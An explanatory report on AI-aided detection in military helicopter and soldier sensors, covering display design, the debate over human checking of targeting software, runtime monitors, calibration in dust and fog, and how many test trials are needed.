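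The crew also need to know when the sensor has stopped working, because a failed sensor and an empty landscape can both produce a display with no marks. In tests of an infrared search pod for the F/A-18 fighter, aircrew had to restart the pod several times. DOT&E found that software updates raised the average time between failures from 4 hours to 12, but the requirement was 40. If failures occur at a constant rate, a pod that averages 12 hours between failures has a 15 percent chance of failing on a two-hour flight, compared with 5 percent for one that meets the requirement.

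For a soldier with a see-through display, the main problem may be delay. The soldier sees the real scene at once, but the mark showing a detected object appears slightly late. If the head turns at 100 degrees a second and the mark is 50 milliseconds behind, the mark appears 5 degrees away from its object. At a range of 100 metres, that is nearly 9 metres, far enough to put the mark on a different person. When the display shows camera video instead, the image and mark can arrive together, so the mark stays on its object. However, the whole view then lags behind the head, which can cause nausea.

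Battery capacity limits how much processing a soldier's equipment can do. Cold severely reduced battery performance in the sights of Javelin antitank missiles during a test in Alaska in March 2023, according to DOT&E. If a headset battery lasted eight hours in mild weather and a third less in the cold, a 72-hour mission in the cold would take 14 batteries instead of nine. Designers can save power by running the detector on fewer frames, but the tracker then has longer gaps to bridge. Tracking tests at 30 frames a second therefore don't establish how well a headset that runs at 10 will track targets.

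### What to show and when

The best time to show a mark depends on how quickly someone has to act. Obstacle marks should appear as soon as the software confirms them, because a delay would be unacceptable during a landing. When a soldier is studying drone video from a safe position, the software could wait to add its marks until the soldier has searched the whole scene, which should reduce both complacency and tunnelling. The medical findings make this a reasonable choice, but they are only indirect evidence for it.

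A plain box is a sensible default for marking a detection. In the 2022 experiment, it caused no clear increase in frustration, and it surrounded the figure without covering the camouflage that soldiers needed to see. Boxes are less suitable when targets are close together, because the boxes overlap and add clutter.

Confidence is harder to show well. The 2022 Army paper cites an experiment in which showing the software's confidence reduced tunnelling in a computer-aided detection task. It also cites many studies in which people misread probabilities shown through colour or brightness. It suggests putting the confidence beside an ordinary box, perhaps as a frequency such as "right 7 times in 10". This helps only if the number is accurate in the current conditions. The Air Force recogniser described earlier reported high confidence even when it was usually wrong, so showing its confidence would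 have been worse than showing none. If nobody has measured how often detections with a given score are correct in dust, the display should omit the score and mark the detection as unverified.

Operators should be able to call up the raw image with a single control, since an enhanced image may contain objects added by the software that aren't in the scene. The enhancement studies described earlier measured what detectors found, so they don't show whether a tired operator would notice the difference between the two images. Showing both images all the time would be safer in principle, but each would be smaller, making it harder to see a distant person who is already only a few pixels wide.

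A predicted position needs to look different from an observed one. A dashed circle that grows with the tracker's uncertainty would be better than a solid box because it shows the area where the object might be. With the position errors calculated earlier, the circle would almost reach the next vehicle in close traffic after 3 seconds without a detection, and the operator could see that it no longer identifies a single truck. This design is based on calculated tracking errors, and a trial would still have to establish whether crews understand the circle under pressure.

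Users also need a quick way to remove all the marks from the display. Barnett told DefenseScoop that Anduril's controls include one that clears the display to the soldier's own view, and that some functions that used to take 21 button presses now take two. Clearing the display works with see-through glasses, but at night, with camera video in front of both eyes, the soldier still depends on the camera after the marks are gone.

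### The dispute over human checking

Better displays can't help if detections appear faster than people can judge them. Witnesses made this argument to Congress's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission on 16 September 2026, mainly about software that recommends targets for strikes. In Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026), the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn says "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She argued that the person who presses it often lacks the time, information or ability to challenge the recommendation. To illustrate the pressure, she said that AI in Ukraine had cut decision times from hours to minutes.

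The commission opened the hearing with a case from Iraq. In 2004, Army squad leader Nick Ellison met two young men firing a machine gun from a car in Kirkuk. He made eye contact with one, saw panic and told his soldiers to hold their fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. A thermal camera with 0.1 milliradian per pixel shows a face at 500 metres as about three pixels wide, so an operator using one could not have read the man's expression, even with unlimited time.

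The official hearing page for the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* lists no Pentagon official among the witnesses, so the military's case has to come from earlier statements. Lyngaas (2026), in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that spring that "humans make decisions" and that AI was not making lethal decisions. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, praised the Maven software for replacing eight or nine systems that people had moved detections between by hand. Commanders also want speed because the side that decides first has an advantage.

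Hegseth's answer is about who makes the decision, whereas the witnesses doubted whether that person could recognise a mistake. Both could be right, because an operator may have full authority to reject a mark but have no evidence for doing so.

If recognition software cuts a 60-second search to six seconds, in line with the time saving Ratches reported, the operator could spend the other 54 seconds judging what the software found. But commanders could instead use that time to process more targets. If a careful check takes 20 seconds, one operator can make 180 an hour. If 600 marks an hour arrive, the operator has only six seconds for each. Limiting the number of marks per operator is therefore as important to safety as anything on the display.

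War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* goes further than the critics, arguing that current oversight cannot work at machine speed. It proposes that allied governments redesign oversight and agree in advance which judgements must remain human. At the hearing, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, cautioned against blaming AI for every problem, since it can also help verify intelligence. He wanted the Pentagon to collect data on whether AI-assisted systems had identified their targets correctly.

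The case that critics cite most lacks such data. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, a missile hit a school in Minab and killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials. U.S. military investigators have said that American forces were probably responsible, but the Pentagon has not released their findings or said whether AI helped select the school. The strike shows how much harm a wrong target can do, but it is not yet evidence for either side of the argument about human checking.

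A trial could give an authority much better evidence about aided recognition in dust. Mysyshyn called for testing under realistic time pressure, including testing whether operators can interrupt the system. Evaluators could add known false marks to recorded dust flights at the rate expected in service and count how many the operators reject. If operators reject 90 percent in clear air but 20 percent in dust, the authority should give their approval less weight in dust.

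## Catching errors during use and falling back safely

If operators can't recognise false marks in dust, the system needs another way to show when its output is unreliable. A runtime monitor is a separate function that checks the learned component during use and flags or blocks output the crew should not trust. The easiest signal to monitor is the detector's own confidence score, but in dust and fog the score becomes a poor guide to whether a mark is correct.

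### Calibration and why fog breaks it

A detector is calibrated if its confidence scores match how often it is right, so that detections scored 0.8 are correct about 80 percent of the time (*Generalization Under Scrutiny*, 2026). Training does not ensure calibration. *The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes* (2026), a study of person detection in infrared, cites the well-known finding that deep networks are systematically overconfident.

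The usual measure is expected calibration error. Evaluators sort the reports into bins by score, compare the average score in each bin with the share that is correct, and average the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{share correct}_b - \text{average score}_b\bigr|$$

The figures below are invented, for 1,000 reports from the same detector in each condition.

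| Average score in bin | Reports, clear air | Correct, clear air | Reports, fog | Correct, fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 200 | 58% | 500 | 40% |
| 0.80 | 300 | 81% | 300 | 55% |
| 0.95 | 500 | 94% | 200 | 70% |
| **Calibration error** | | **0.012** | | **0.225** |

The detector's average confidence score falls in fog from 0.84 to 0.73, but its accuracy falls much further, from 83 to 51 percent. An operator who learned in clear air that a score of 0.95 means "almost certainly right" would be wrong about three in ten detections with that score in fog. Calibration error also covers only the detections a detector reports, so one that misses every person in the fog can still have zero calibration error.

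Temperature scaling is the standard correction. It divides the detector's raw score $f$ by a number $T$ before converting it to a confidence:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-f/T}}$$

A raw score of 3 gives a confidence of 0.95 when the temperature $T$ is 1 and 0.82 when $T$ is 2. Developers choose the $T$ that best fits a set of labelled images, so a correction fitted to clear-air images suits clear air. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested this on satellite images with added cloud. For one group of models, the calibration error was 0.400 before temperature scaling and 0.403 after. The correction can also make models more confident in their wrong answers, as happened in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) when temperatures fitted on one collection of chest X-rays were applied to another.

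Refitting $T$ on foggy images would only partly help. In the table, reports with a confidence of 0.60 are right only 40 percent of the time, but no temperature can bring their confidence below 0.5, because dividing a positive raw score by $T$ leaves it positive.

### A guarantee that depends on the weather

Conformal prediction replaces trust in the score with a count of past errors. One version, conformal risk control, chooses the detector's threshold. Developers take $n$ labelled images, measure the average share of objects missed at each threshold, $\hat{R}(\tau)$, and choose the highest threshold $\tau$ that satisfies

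$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat{R}(\tau) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of misses they will accept. With a budget of 20 percent and 100 images, the measured miss rate may be at most 19.2 percent. With only 20 images it may be at most 16 percent, because a small sample is weaker evidence.

The expected share of objects missed in a new image is then no more than $\alpha$, however badly calibrated the detector is. This bound is an average over many images, so the share missed during any one landing can be higher. It also requires the new image to be exchangeable with the calibration images, meaning that it might just as well have been one of them. An image taken in thick dust is not exchangeable with images taken in clear air, so the guarantee no longer holds, and nothing on the display shows this.

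Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, tested thresholds on real road images, with a limit of 20 percent on missed objects. A single threshold for fog, rain, sand and snow missed 25 percent of objects in fog. A threshold set on clear days missed 28 to 36 percent at night. Separate thresholds for each condition brought misses back within the limit, but at night they produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, which would make any display useless.

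Separate thresholds also require the system to identify the weather, and the camera-based weather estimators that Taylor and colleagues tried could not isolate fog. The detector produced no box at all for 11 to 18 percent of objects, and no threshold can recover those. It therefore could not achieve a 5 percent miss rate, however many false alarms a buyer was willing to accept.

The same method can add a margin around a detector's box. In *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) enlarged the boxes around runways by an average of 7 to 12 pixels a side. They aimed for at least 70 percent of the boxes to contain the whole runway, and 74 to 77 percent did. This confirms that the method works when test and calibration images match, but a landing aid would need a far higher target and therefore larger boxes.

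### Five kinds of monitor

Since both methods fail when conditions change, something has to detect the change. The table lists monitors from the simplest to the most complex.

| Monitor | What it catches | What it misses | False alarms it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor health and image quality | Frozen video, saturation, heavy blur, very low contrast | Wrong marks in images of normal quality | Harmless scenes that look odd, such as a plain snowfield |
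| Approved range | Flight outside the stated height, speed, light or weather | Errors inside the range, and conditions that no instrument measures | Flights just outside a limit, where the detector still works |
| Agreement between sensors | A fault or false target that affects one sensor | Objects that every sensor misses | Real objects that only one sensor can show, and misaligned images |
| Consistency over time | Marks that flicker, jump or change label | Steady errors, such as a hot rock | Real objects that appear suddenly or pass behind dust |
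| Unfamiliar inputs | Images or objects unlike the training data | Errors on images that look familiar | Unfamiliar images that the detector handles correctly |

Health checks can be simple. A live camera's noise changes in every frame, so two identical frames mean that the video has frozen. Image-quality checks compare properties such as brightness and contrast with limits from the training images. A range check is a list of rules that engineers can verify line by line. However, each rule needs a measurement, and a helicopter usually has no measurement of dust.

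Sensors that share a weakness can agree and still be wrong. For example, fog that blocks both a ladar and a thermal camera leaves both images empty, even if a target is present.

Monitors for unfamiliar inputs usually check the detector's internal values. One design records the minimum and maximum of each value in a late layer of the network during correct detections in training, then flags any detection with a value outside those limits. This can catch cases where the detector confidently mislabels an unfamiliar object. However, *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) notes that a detector may instead ignore an unknown object, and a monitor that examines only reported boxes can't catch that.

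### What monitors caught in experiments

The most relevant aviation test is Dario, Chenevier and colleagues' *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026). It used a small detector that finds runways in computer-generated landing images. The detector made an error in 20.2 percent of 2,212 test images. One monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the approved approach path. Another checked each image's brightness, colour saturation, variety of pixel values and number of edges. A third checked the values inside the detector's network. The last column is calculated from the published rates.

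| Monitor | Errors caught, % of all images | Correct outputs rejected, % of all images | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 20.2% |
| Approach path | 4.6 | 15.9 | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 4.1 | 15.0 | 19.9% |
| Internal values | 4.0 | 6.6 | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7 | 31.1 | 17.7% |

Together the monitors caught 48 percent of the errors, but they rejected 41 percent of all images, and rejecting that many at random would have caught about 41 percent of the errors. The accepted images were only slightly more reliable than with no monitor. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other but reject too many good outputs for safety-critical use. The monitors were deliberately simple, so more sophisticated ones may do better.

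In the heaviest simulated fog, the detector made errors in 29.3 percent of images. The image-property monitor caught nearly all of them, but it also rejected 94 percent of the images on which the detector was right. In effect, it was detecting fog, which is useful for deciding when to switch the system off but not for choosing which marks to believe.

The same monitor barely responded to frosted-glass blur. At medium strength, the blur nearly doubled the share of images with errors, to 38.6 percent, but the monitor rejected 19.4 percent of images, about as many as without the blur. A smeared window could have a similar effect, so testers need to try each kind of degradation separately.

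In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) trained a monitor to predict whether a detector has missed a person. The monitor compares the detector's internal values with those of a large general-purpose vision network and rejects the image if they don't fit together. On ordinary photographs, the threshold allowed false alarms for 5 percent of good images.

| Share of people found in accepted images | Ordinary photographs | Rain, snow and fog |
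|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 64.3% | 66.1% |
| Three standard monitors for unfamiliar inputs | 65.1–65.5% | 67.3–68.3% |
| Monitor trained on missed people | 84.5% | 71.4% |

The standard monitors barely helped on ordinary photographs, because a detector often misses people in scenes that are not unusual. Training on actual misses helped a great deal, but most of the benefit disappeared in bad weather. Even there, more than a quarter of the people in accepted images remained undetected. Running the second network also takes a lot of processing power, which is scarce in a soldier's headset.

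Monitoring a detector over several frames works only slightly better than monitoring single frames. *TRIM* (2026) monitored the internal values of a detector that locates objects in three dimensions. At the setting that caught 80 percent of errors, the false alarm rate was 50 percent with several frames and 54 percent with single frames. Catching 95 percent of errors with several frames raised the false alarm rate to 76 percent, and a crew would soon ignore a monitor that gave so many false alarms.

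These experiments used colour images or three-dimensional road scenes rather than thermal video in dust, so the rates would differ in a military system. They still give little reason to expect a monitor to identify individual wrong marks reliably. Detecting that overall conditions have deteriorated is easier, and it is safer to rely on a monitor for that.

### Limiting what the learned part can cause

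Designers can also assume that the learned component will sometimes fail, and build the system to limit the consequences. In an arrangement called Simplex, the learned component proposes an action and simple conventional software checks it against fixed safety limits. If the action breaks a limit, the conventional software substitutes a safe action. This suits regulators because engineers can verify the conventional software, which is the critical part.

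For obstacle avoidance, the check needs its own way of finding obstacles. Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Verifiable Obstacle Detection*, analysed a conventional lidar algorithm and proved which obstacles it must find. An obstacle at distance $x$ is certain to be detected if its height is at least

$$y = kx + b$$

where $k$ and $b$ depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings. If $k$ were 0.01 and $b$ were 0.2 metres, the algorithm would find anything at least 0.7 metres high at 50 metres. Designers can then work out the highest speed at which a car can stop in time. No comparable proof exists for a large neural detector.

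Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Synergistic Simplex* that the original design's guarantee covers only whether an obstacle exists, not what it is, and that the design can respond only with a full stop. Before stopping, their new version lets the learned part propose another action within the safety limits, which avoids some unnecessary stops. Both versions depend on the lidar working as the proof assumes, so dust that blocks its pulses removes the guarantee. A helicopter close to the ground in brownout also can't simply stop where it is.

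A camera-based landing aid is a much better fit because a runway has a known shape and position, so conventional software can check whether the network's answer is geometrically possible. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method that satellite navigation receivers use to find faulty signals. The network estimates the image positions of the four runway corners, which gives eight coordinates. Calculating the aircraft's position and orientation requires six numbers, which leaves two for checking.

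The software finds the aircraft position that best fits all four corners, calculates where the corners should appear from there, and adds up the squared mismatches relative to the predicted uncertainty. If the uncertainties are accurate, the chance that this sum exceeds $s$ without a fault is

$$e^{-s/2}$$

A limit of 13.8 gives one false alarm per 1,000 images. In one example, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. No aircraft position could fit both that corner estimate and the others, so the check rejected it. The check misses errors that shift all the corners together in a way that matches a different viewpoint, because the wrong position then fits perfectly.

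A later extension, *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026), calculates how large the position error could be even if the check has missed a fault. This bound, called the protection level, holds with a stated probability. Suppose a landing can tolerate an error of 10 metres. If the protection level is 7 metres, the crew can use the landing aid. If it rises to 14 metres, the system signals that it is unavailable, and the crew use other instruments or go around, which means breaking off the landing and climbing away. An unnecessary go-around uses extra fuel and time, but crews practise the manoeuvre and can nearly always make it.

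Identification lacks both of these advantages. No map shows what kind of vehicle should be on a road, so conventional software has nothing reliable to check the label "hostile" against. It can reject impossible answers, such as a tank 1 metre long, but size may not distinguish a tractor from an armoured car. Radio reports of friendly positions can override a hostile label, but the lack of a report does not show that a vehicle is hostile, since civilians don't send such reports and a friendly transmitter may have failed.

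There is no equivalent of the go-around either, because removing a mark may hide a real threat, while leaving it may endanger someone the software has mislabelled. Designers can, however, limit the label's effect. Conventional software can restrict the display to "vehicle" or "person", prevent a label from starting any further action and require fresh evidence from another source before an operator records an identification. These limits stop a wrong label from causing harm on its own, but they don't make labels more accurate.

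### When dust thickens on an approach

A helicopter is approaching a landing site at 40 knots, about 21 metres a second, with a thermal detector marking wires, vehicles and people. Rising dust reduces the contrast in the thermal image below the lowest level at which the detector found enough wires in trials. The designers set the monitor to give a warning only after the contrast has stayed low for half a second, because a warning that responded to every frame would flicker with each gust.

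The aircraft keeps moving during that delay. In the earlier example, the detector had to find a wire at 185 metres. A wire just beyond the confirmed stretch may go unmarked when the dust arrives, so the monitor's half-second delay raises the required range to about 196 metres. Designers therefore have to set the monitor's delay and the detector's range together.

When the monitor trips, a tone sounds, and the display reads "Wire marks lost" and shows what is still available. A message such as "input outside distribution" would leave the crew to work out what it meant for the landing.

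| Function | State | What the crew can rely on |
|---|---|---|
| New wire marks | Lost | Nothing: an empty display no longer suggests a clear path |
| Wires already confirmed | Kept as dashed lines, with their age | Their positions, while navigation is accurate |
| Vehicle and person marks | Last positions shown briefly, approvals cancelled | Where the objects were, not where they are |
| Radar | Working | Large obstacles, but not every wire |
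| Flight instruments and terrain database | Working | Height, attitude and the shape of the ground, but not new obstacles |

Keeping the confirmed wires avoids the flaw in the earlier hazard analysis, in which a line vanished as soon as the camera lost sight of the wire. The crew follow a rule agreed before the flight, so that they do not have to work out what to do in the few seconds they have to react. The rule is to climb away if the wire marks are lost before the landing site is in sight. Very close to the ground, where climbing through the cloud could be more dangerous than landing, the rule may be to complete the landing on instruments.

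Once the crew are clear, the contrast may recover briefly as the dust drifts. The marks should return only after the contrast has stayed above a higher limit for several seconds and the crew have accepted their return. Otherwise the marks could reappear during the next approach just long enough for the crew to start relying on them again.

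## Designing tests and deciding how much evidence is enough

The monitor in the last example removes the wire marks when contrast drops below the lowest level at which the detector found enough wires in trials. How far a crew can trust that limit depends on how many trials were used to set it. If testers flew ten approaches at that contrast and the detector found the wire every time, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26 percent. Showing a miss rate below 1 percent takes hundreds of approaches, and they are useful only if the testers measured the dust and knew where the wires were.

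### From recorded images to real users

Testers usually begin with the cheapest evidence and work towards the most realistic.

| Stage | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded imagery | Misses and false alarms on thousands of known scenes, repeatable after every change to the model | Performance in conditions nobody filmed |
| Simulation | Rare or dangerous situations, such as a wire across the path in brownout | Errors caused by details the simulation leaves out |
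| Hardware on the ground | Whether the real camera, processor and display work together fast enough | Performance in a real rotor-wash cloud |
| Flight trials | The whole system in real dust, with the aircraft's motion and vibration | Rare failures, because flights are few |
| Field trials with ordinary users | Whether crews or soldiers notice the marks and judge them correctly | The exact cause of each failure, because many things vary at once |

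Recorded imagery provides by far the most data, but it loses value as developers reuse it. If a developer tries 20 versions of a detector on the same 200 targets, and each version truly finds 80 percent, the best score may be about 85 percent by chance. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of American military systems that contain AI, therefore requires an independent test set that testers withhold from developers. This set shares no images with the sets used for training, tuning or earlier tests, and it includes conditions absent from them.

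Tests on the real hardware can reveal faults that image tests on a workstation miss. Engineers often compress a network to fit the aircraft's smaller processor, which can change the network's output. The network may also run more slowly on that processor. At 10 frames a second instead of 30, a tracker that needs five frames to confirm a wire takes a third of a second longer, and a helicopter at 40 knots flies another 7 metres in that time.

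Field trials also test how well people perform with the system. The Army's infantry company did worse with its new headset than with its old equipment, which no test of the software alone would have shown. Under the manual, testers must evaluate whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react to it, including when the system leaves the conditions it was built for.

Results from different stages of testing can be hard to combine. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Seif, Sonanis and colleagues, 2024) attributes this partly to the way the Pentagon divides the work among contractors, developmental testers and operational testers, who have different aims and test with different degrees of realism. A simple precaution is to record the raw video on every flight and replay it through the laboratory version of the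 system. If the laboratory version marks different objects from those marked in flight, its earlier scores don't describe the system that flew.

### Measuring the dust and the targets

A transmissometer measures an obscurant by sending a beam of known strength through it and recording how much reaches the other side. The transmission law given earlier then yields the extinction coefficient. If 20 percent of the beam crosses 50 metres of dust, the coefficient is about 32 per kilometre, and only 4 percent would cross 100 metres of the same cloud. The beam should use the same band as the sensor. Air samplers beside the beam collect dust for weighing and sizing, which testers need if the maker states its limit in grams per square metre.

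A fixed beam can give a misleading measure of the dust between the camera and the target, because a rotor-wash cloud is uneven and the aircraft looks through a different part of it. Testers can measure along the camera's line of sight by placing two large plates next to the target and heating one. If the plates differ by 10 °C and the thermal camera records a difference of 1.5 °C, about 15 percent of the contrast is getting through. Each plate must cover several pixels, or blur will make the dust seem thicker than it is.

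Transmission readings need to be frequent and share a clock with the video. If a plume lets through 60 percent of the radiation one second and none the next, the average is 30 percent, a level at which the detector never operates.

Testers can measure vehicle positions to within a few centimetres by fitting the vehicles with satellite receivers that use correction signals. Wires sag, so surveyors have to measure several points along each one. Software then uses the aircraft's position and the camera's direction to calculate where every target should appear in the image. If the receiver and camera clocks differ by half a second, a truck moving at 15 metres a second will be 7.5 metres from its recorded position, and a correct mark may count as both a miss and a false alarm. Testers also have to log every stray vehicle and animal on the range, or correct marks on those will count as false alarms.

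Even a clear result is hard to use if nobody measured the dust. Suppose one detector finds 18 of 20 trucks on Monday and another finds 12 of 20 on Tuesday. The second may be the better detector if Monday's dust let through 40 percent of the contrast and Tuesday's let through only 10 percent. Without those measurements, an authority can't tell which operating conditions either result applies to, and nobody can recreate the dust to check. Testers should also set the limits for a valid run before the trial and keep every run that falls within them, so that nobody can discard poor results afterwards.

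### How many trials are enough

If a detector misses a share $p$ of targets, the chance that it finds all of $n$ independent targets is $(1-p)^n$. To show with 95 percent confidence that the miss rate is below 1 percent, testers need enough trials that a detector with a 1 percent miss rate would have no more than a 5 percent chance of passing:

$$0.99^n \le 0.05$$

The smallest number that satisfies this is 299. A test that allows a miss has to be longer, as the table shows. The last column gives the chance that a detector with a true miss rate of 0.5 percent, half the maximum allowed, will pass.

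| Misses allowed | Trials needed | Chance that the better detector passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% |

The shortest test is therefore a bad choice for the maker, whose detector would fail it nearly four times in five despite being good enough. Even a detector that misses one target in 1,000 would fail about a quarter of the time.

Testers need to choose the row before they start. If they plan 299 trials, see one miss and then carry on to 473, a detector with a 1 percent miss rate has two chances to pass. Its overall chance of passing rises from 5 to about 7.6 percent, and further extensions would raise it again.

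For small rates, a test without failures has to last about three divided by the rate. Showing fewer than one false alert in ten flight hours takes about 30 hours over target-free ground without an alert. In the earlier wire example, the system could miss only one wire in 1,000 in thick dust, and showing that it meets this limit takes 2,995 approaches without a miss. The Army's 2016 brownout trials at Yuma included 64 landings. If there had been a wire in front of the aircraft on every landing and the detector had found them all, the trials would have shown only that its miss rate was below about 4.6 percent.

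### Why 3,000 frames can be worth 20

Video appears to solve the problem, because a camera can record 300 frames in ten seconds. But if a detector misses a truck in one frame, it will probably miss it in the next, since the dust, background and viewing angle have hardly changed. With $N$ frames in total, $m$ frames in each pass and a correlation $\rho$ between results from the same pass, the equivalent number of independent frames is

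$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Ten passes of 300 frames give 3,000 frames. With a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 150.5, so the recording has about as much information as 20 independent frames. If the detector found the truck in 80 percent of the frames, treating the frames as independent would suggest a true rate between 79 and 81 percent. With the equivalent of 20 frames, the true rate could plausibly be from about 56 to 94 percent.

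A faster camera would not help, because even at 3,000 frames per pass, the ten passes would still provide only as much evidence as about 20 independent frames. Taking 30 frames from each of 100 passes would provide as much as about 194, even though that is only 3,000 frames in total. Money for a trial is therefore better spent on more passes than on longer recordings.

Ten passes are too few to estimate the correlation reliably, and the passes may not be independent. Ten passes over the same truck on the same afternoon share the truck's temperature, the soil and the wind. It is usually simpler to score each approach as one trial, which succeeds if the system marks the wire in time. This also matches what the crew need, since marking the wire in 90 percent of frames doesn't help them if the other 10 percent are the last few seconds. The sample sizes in the previous table apply to approaches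 scored this way, provided that testers vary the site, day and target enough to make the approaches independent.

### Covering many conditions with fewer trials

A modest list of test conditions, with four obscurants, three light levels, four ranges and three backgrounds, gives 144 combinations. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the miss rate is below 1 percent takes 299 trials without a miss in each combination, or 43,056 in total. At ten trials per flight hour, that is about 4,300 flight hours.

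Testers could instead spread 299 trials at random over all 144 combinations, but the results would support a claim only about the average miss rate. If all combinations are weighted equally, missing half the targets in one of them adds only about 0.35 percentage points to that average.

Designed experiments offer a compromise. Testers choose a balanced selection of combinations and use regression to estimate the effect of each condition from all the trials together. For results that are either a hit or a miss, the usual form is

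$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 + b_{\text{obscurant}} + b_{\text{light}} + b_{\text{range}} + b_{\text{background}}$$

where $p$ is the probability of detection. Every trial in fog helps to estimate the effect of fog, whatever the light or range. The model needs a baseline and ten differences from it, so testers estimate 11 numbers instead of 144. The table gives the approximate number of trials at which the estimates are, on average, as precise as 299 trials in every combination would make them.

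| Assumption | Numbers to estimate | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Each combination can behave in its own way | 144 | 43,056 |
| Any two conditions can affect each other | 48 | 14,400 |
| No condition affects another | 11 | 3,300 |

The largest saving depends on assuming that test conditions do not interact, but dust and range do. Suppose a detector finds 99 percent of targets in clear air at short range, 97 percent when only dust is added, and 96 percent when only the range is increased. The simplest model predicts 89 percent for dust and long range together, but a longer path through dust also removes more contrast, so the real figure might be 48 percent. Testers can avoid much of this error by using measured contrast in the regression instead of a "dust" label, which is another reason to measure contrast on every run. Even without interactions, rare misses are hard to model because, at a 1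 percent miss rate, 3,300 trials produce only about 33 misses from which to estimate the model's 11 parameters.

If the aim is only to find gross failures, a much smaller design is enough. Sixteen well-chosen trials can include every pair of conditions at least once. But a detector that misses 10 percent of its targets under some pair of conditions has a 90 percent chance of passing a single trial under that pair.

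All these designs also assume that performance changes smoothly between the tested points. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that this assumption tends to make them overestimate how predictable a learned model is. Small changes in the input can cause large changes in the output, and failures can occur anywhere in the tested range, not just at its edges. For example, one detector scored 100 percent on the Army's valley images at 2 and 3 kilometres but 45 percent at 2.5 kilometres.

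The guidebook's remedy is to measure average and worst-case performance separately. A designed experiment can estimate the average. Testers search for the worst cases by using each result to choose the next test. If a detector performs poorly on a truck in front of a dark bank, they vary the bank, the angle and the dust in the next runs until the detector fails or they have no more variations to try. The results don't give a failure rate, because the testers were looking for failures, and including them in the average would make the detector look worse than it is. Finding no failures is weak reassurance unless the search was long and the testers were skilled.

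### When simulation can replace flights

Some tests are too dangerous to fly, such as sending a crew towards a real wire in brownout to see whether the software marks it. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024) sets the rules for using simulated results in place of live ones. Accepted reasons include that a live test would be unsafe, that the real threat or target isn't available, or that the situation is too large to stage.

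The simulation must first be verified, validated and accredited. Verification checks that the software calculates what its designers intended. Validation compares its results with reality. Accreditation is an official decision that the simulation is good enough for a stated use. For operational tests, the agency that runs them makes that decision. A simulation accredited for trucks in desert dust would need a new accreditation for people in snow.

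Engineers can best validate the simulation by using it before a flight to predict how often the detector will find the target in the planned conditions. After the flight, they rerun the simulation with the dust, positions and temperatures that testers measured, and compare the results with the detector's actual performance. They can use any differences to improve the simulation, but then need new flights to validate it, because the manual forbids validating a model with data used to build or adjust it.

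A test can easily include too few trials to check a simulation's prediction. If the simulation predicts 80 percent detection and the system detects 16 of 20 targets in the test, the results match exactly, but the true rate could still be 60 percent. Testers need about 140 independent trials to have an 80 percent chance of noticing that the true rate is 70 percent rather than 80. The manual requires this kind of calculation, called a power analysis, before testing begins.

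As well as the detection rate, engineers should compare contrast, noise, blur and the detector's confidence scores, frame by frame, in real and simulated versions of the same approach. A simulation with too little noise and too little contrast may match the real detection rate because the two errors cancel out, but then give the wrong rate in thicker dust. Experts who judge the images by eye may miss important differences because, according to the guidebook, a learned model can depend on features that people consider irrelevant.

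The two documents differ in emphasis on what to do where no flight data exist. The manual allows testers in some cases to extend results using physical laws, if they understand the limits and calculate the uncertainty. The guidebook cautions that validation methods don't cover conditions where there are no live data and the system may respond very unevenly. Both points apply to dust. Testers can reasonably use the transmission law to calculate how much contrast reaches the camera through a cloud slightly thicker than any in the trial, but they can't use it to predict what a neural network will do with that contrast.

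Testers could reasonably use simulation to search through thousands of situations, then fly a sample that includes the worst ones that are safe to fly. For the wire in brownout, they could film real dust from an aircraft with no wire ahead and insert a simulated wire into the recording. They would still need ground tests with a real wire in measured dust to check that the detector responds to the simulated wire as it does to a real one.

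### What the Pentagon requires and how far it checks

American policy on these questions is recent. In *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems*, a chapter of a 2023 study of the U.S. Air Force, the National Academies found no standard, repeatable process for testing and sustaining AI. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, had not yet published formal guidance. A DOT&E official told the study committee that the office's proven test designs were not sufficient for AI, and repeated the question "How much testing is enough?" Developmental tests usually check whether a system meets its specification, while operational tests check whether it does its job in the field. The committee found that this division was unclear for AI.

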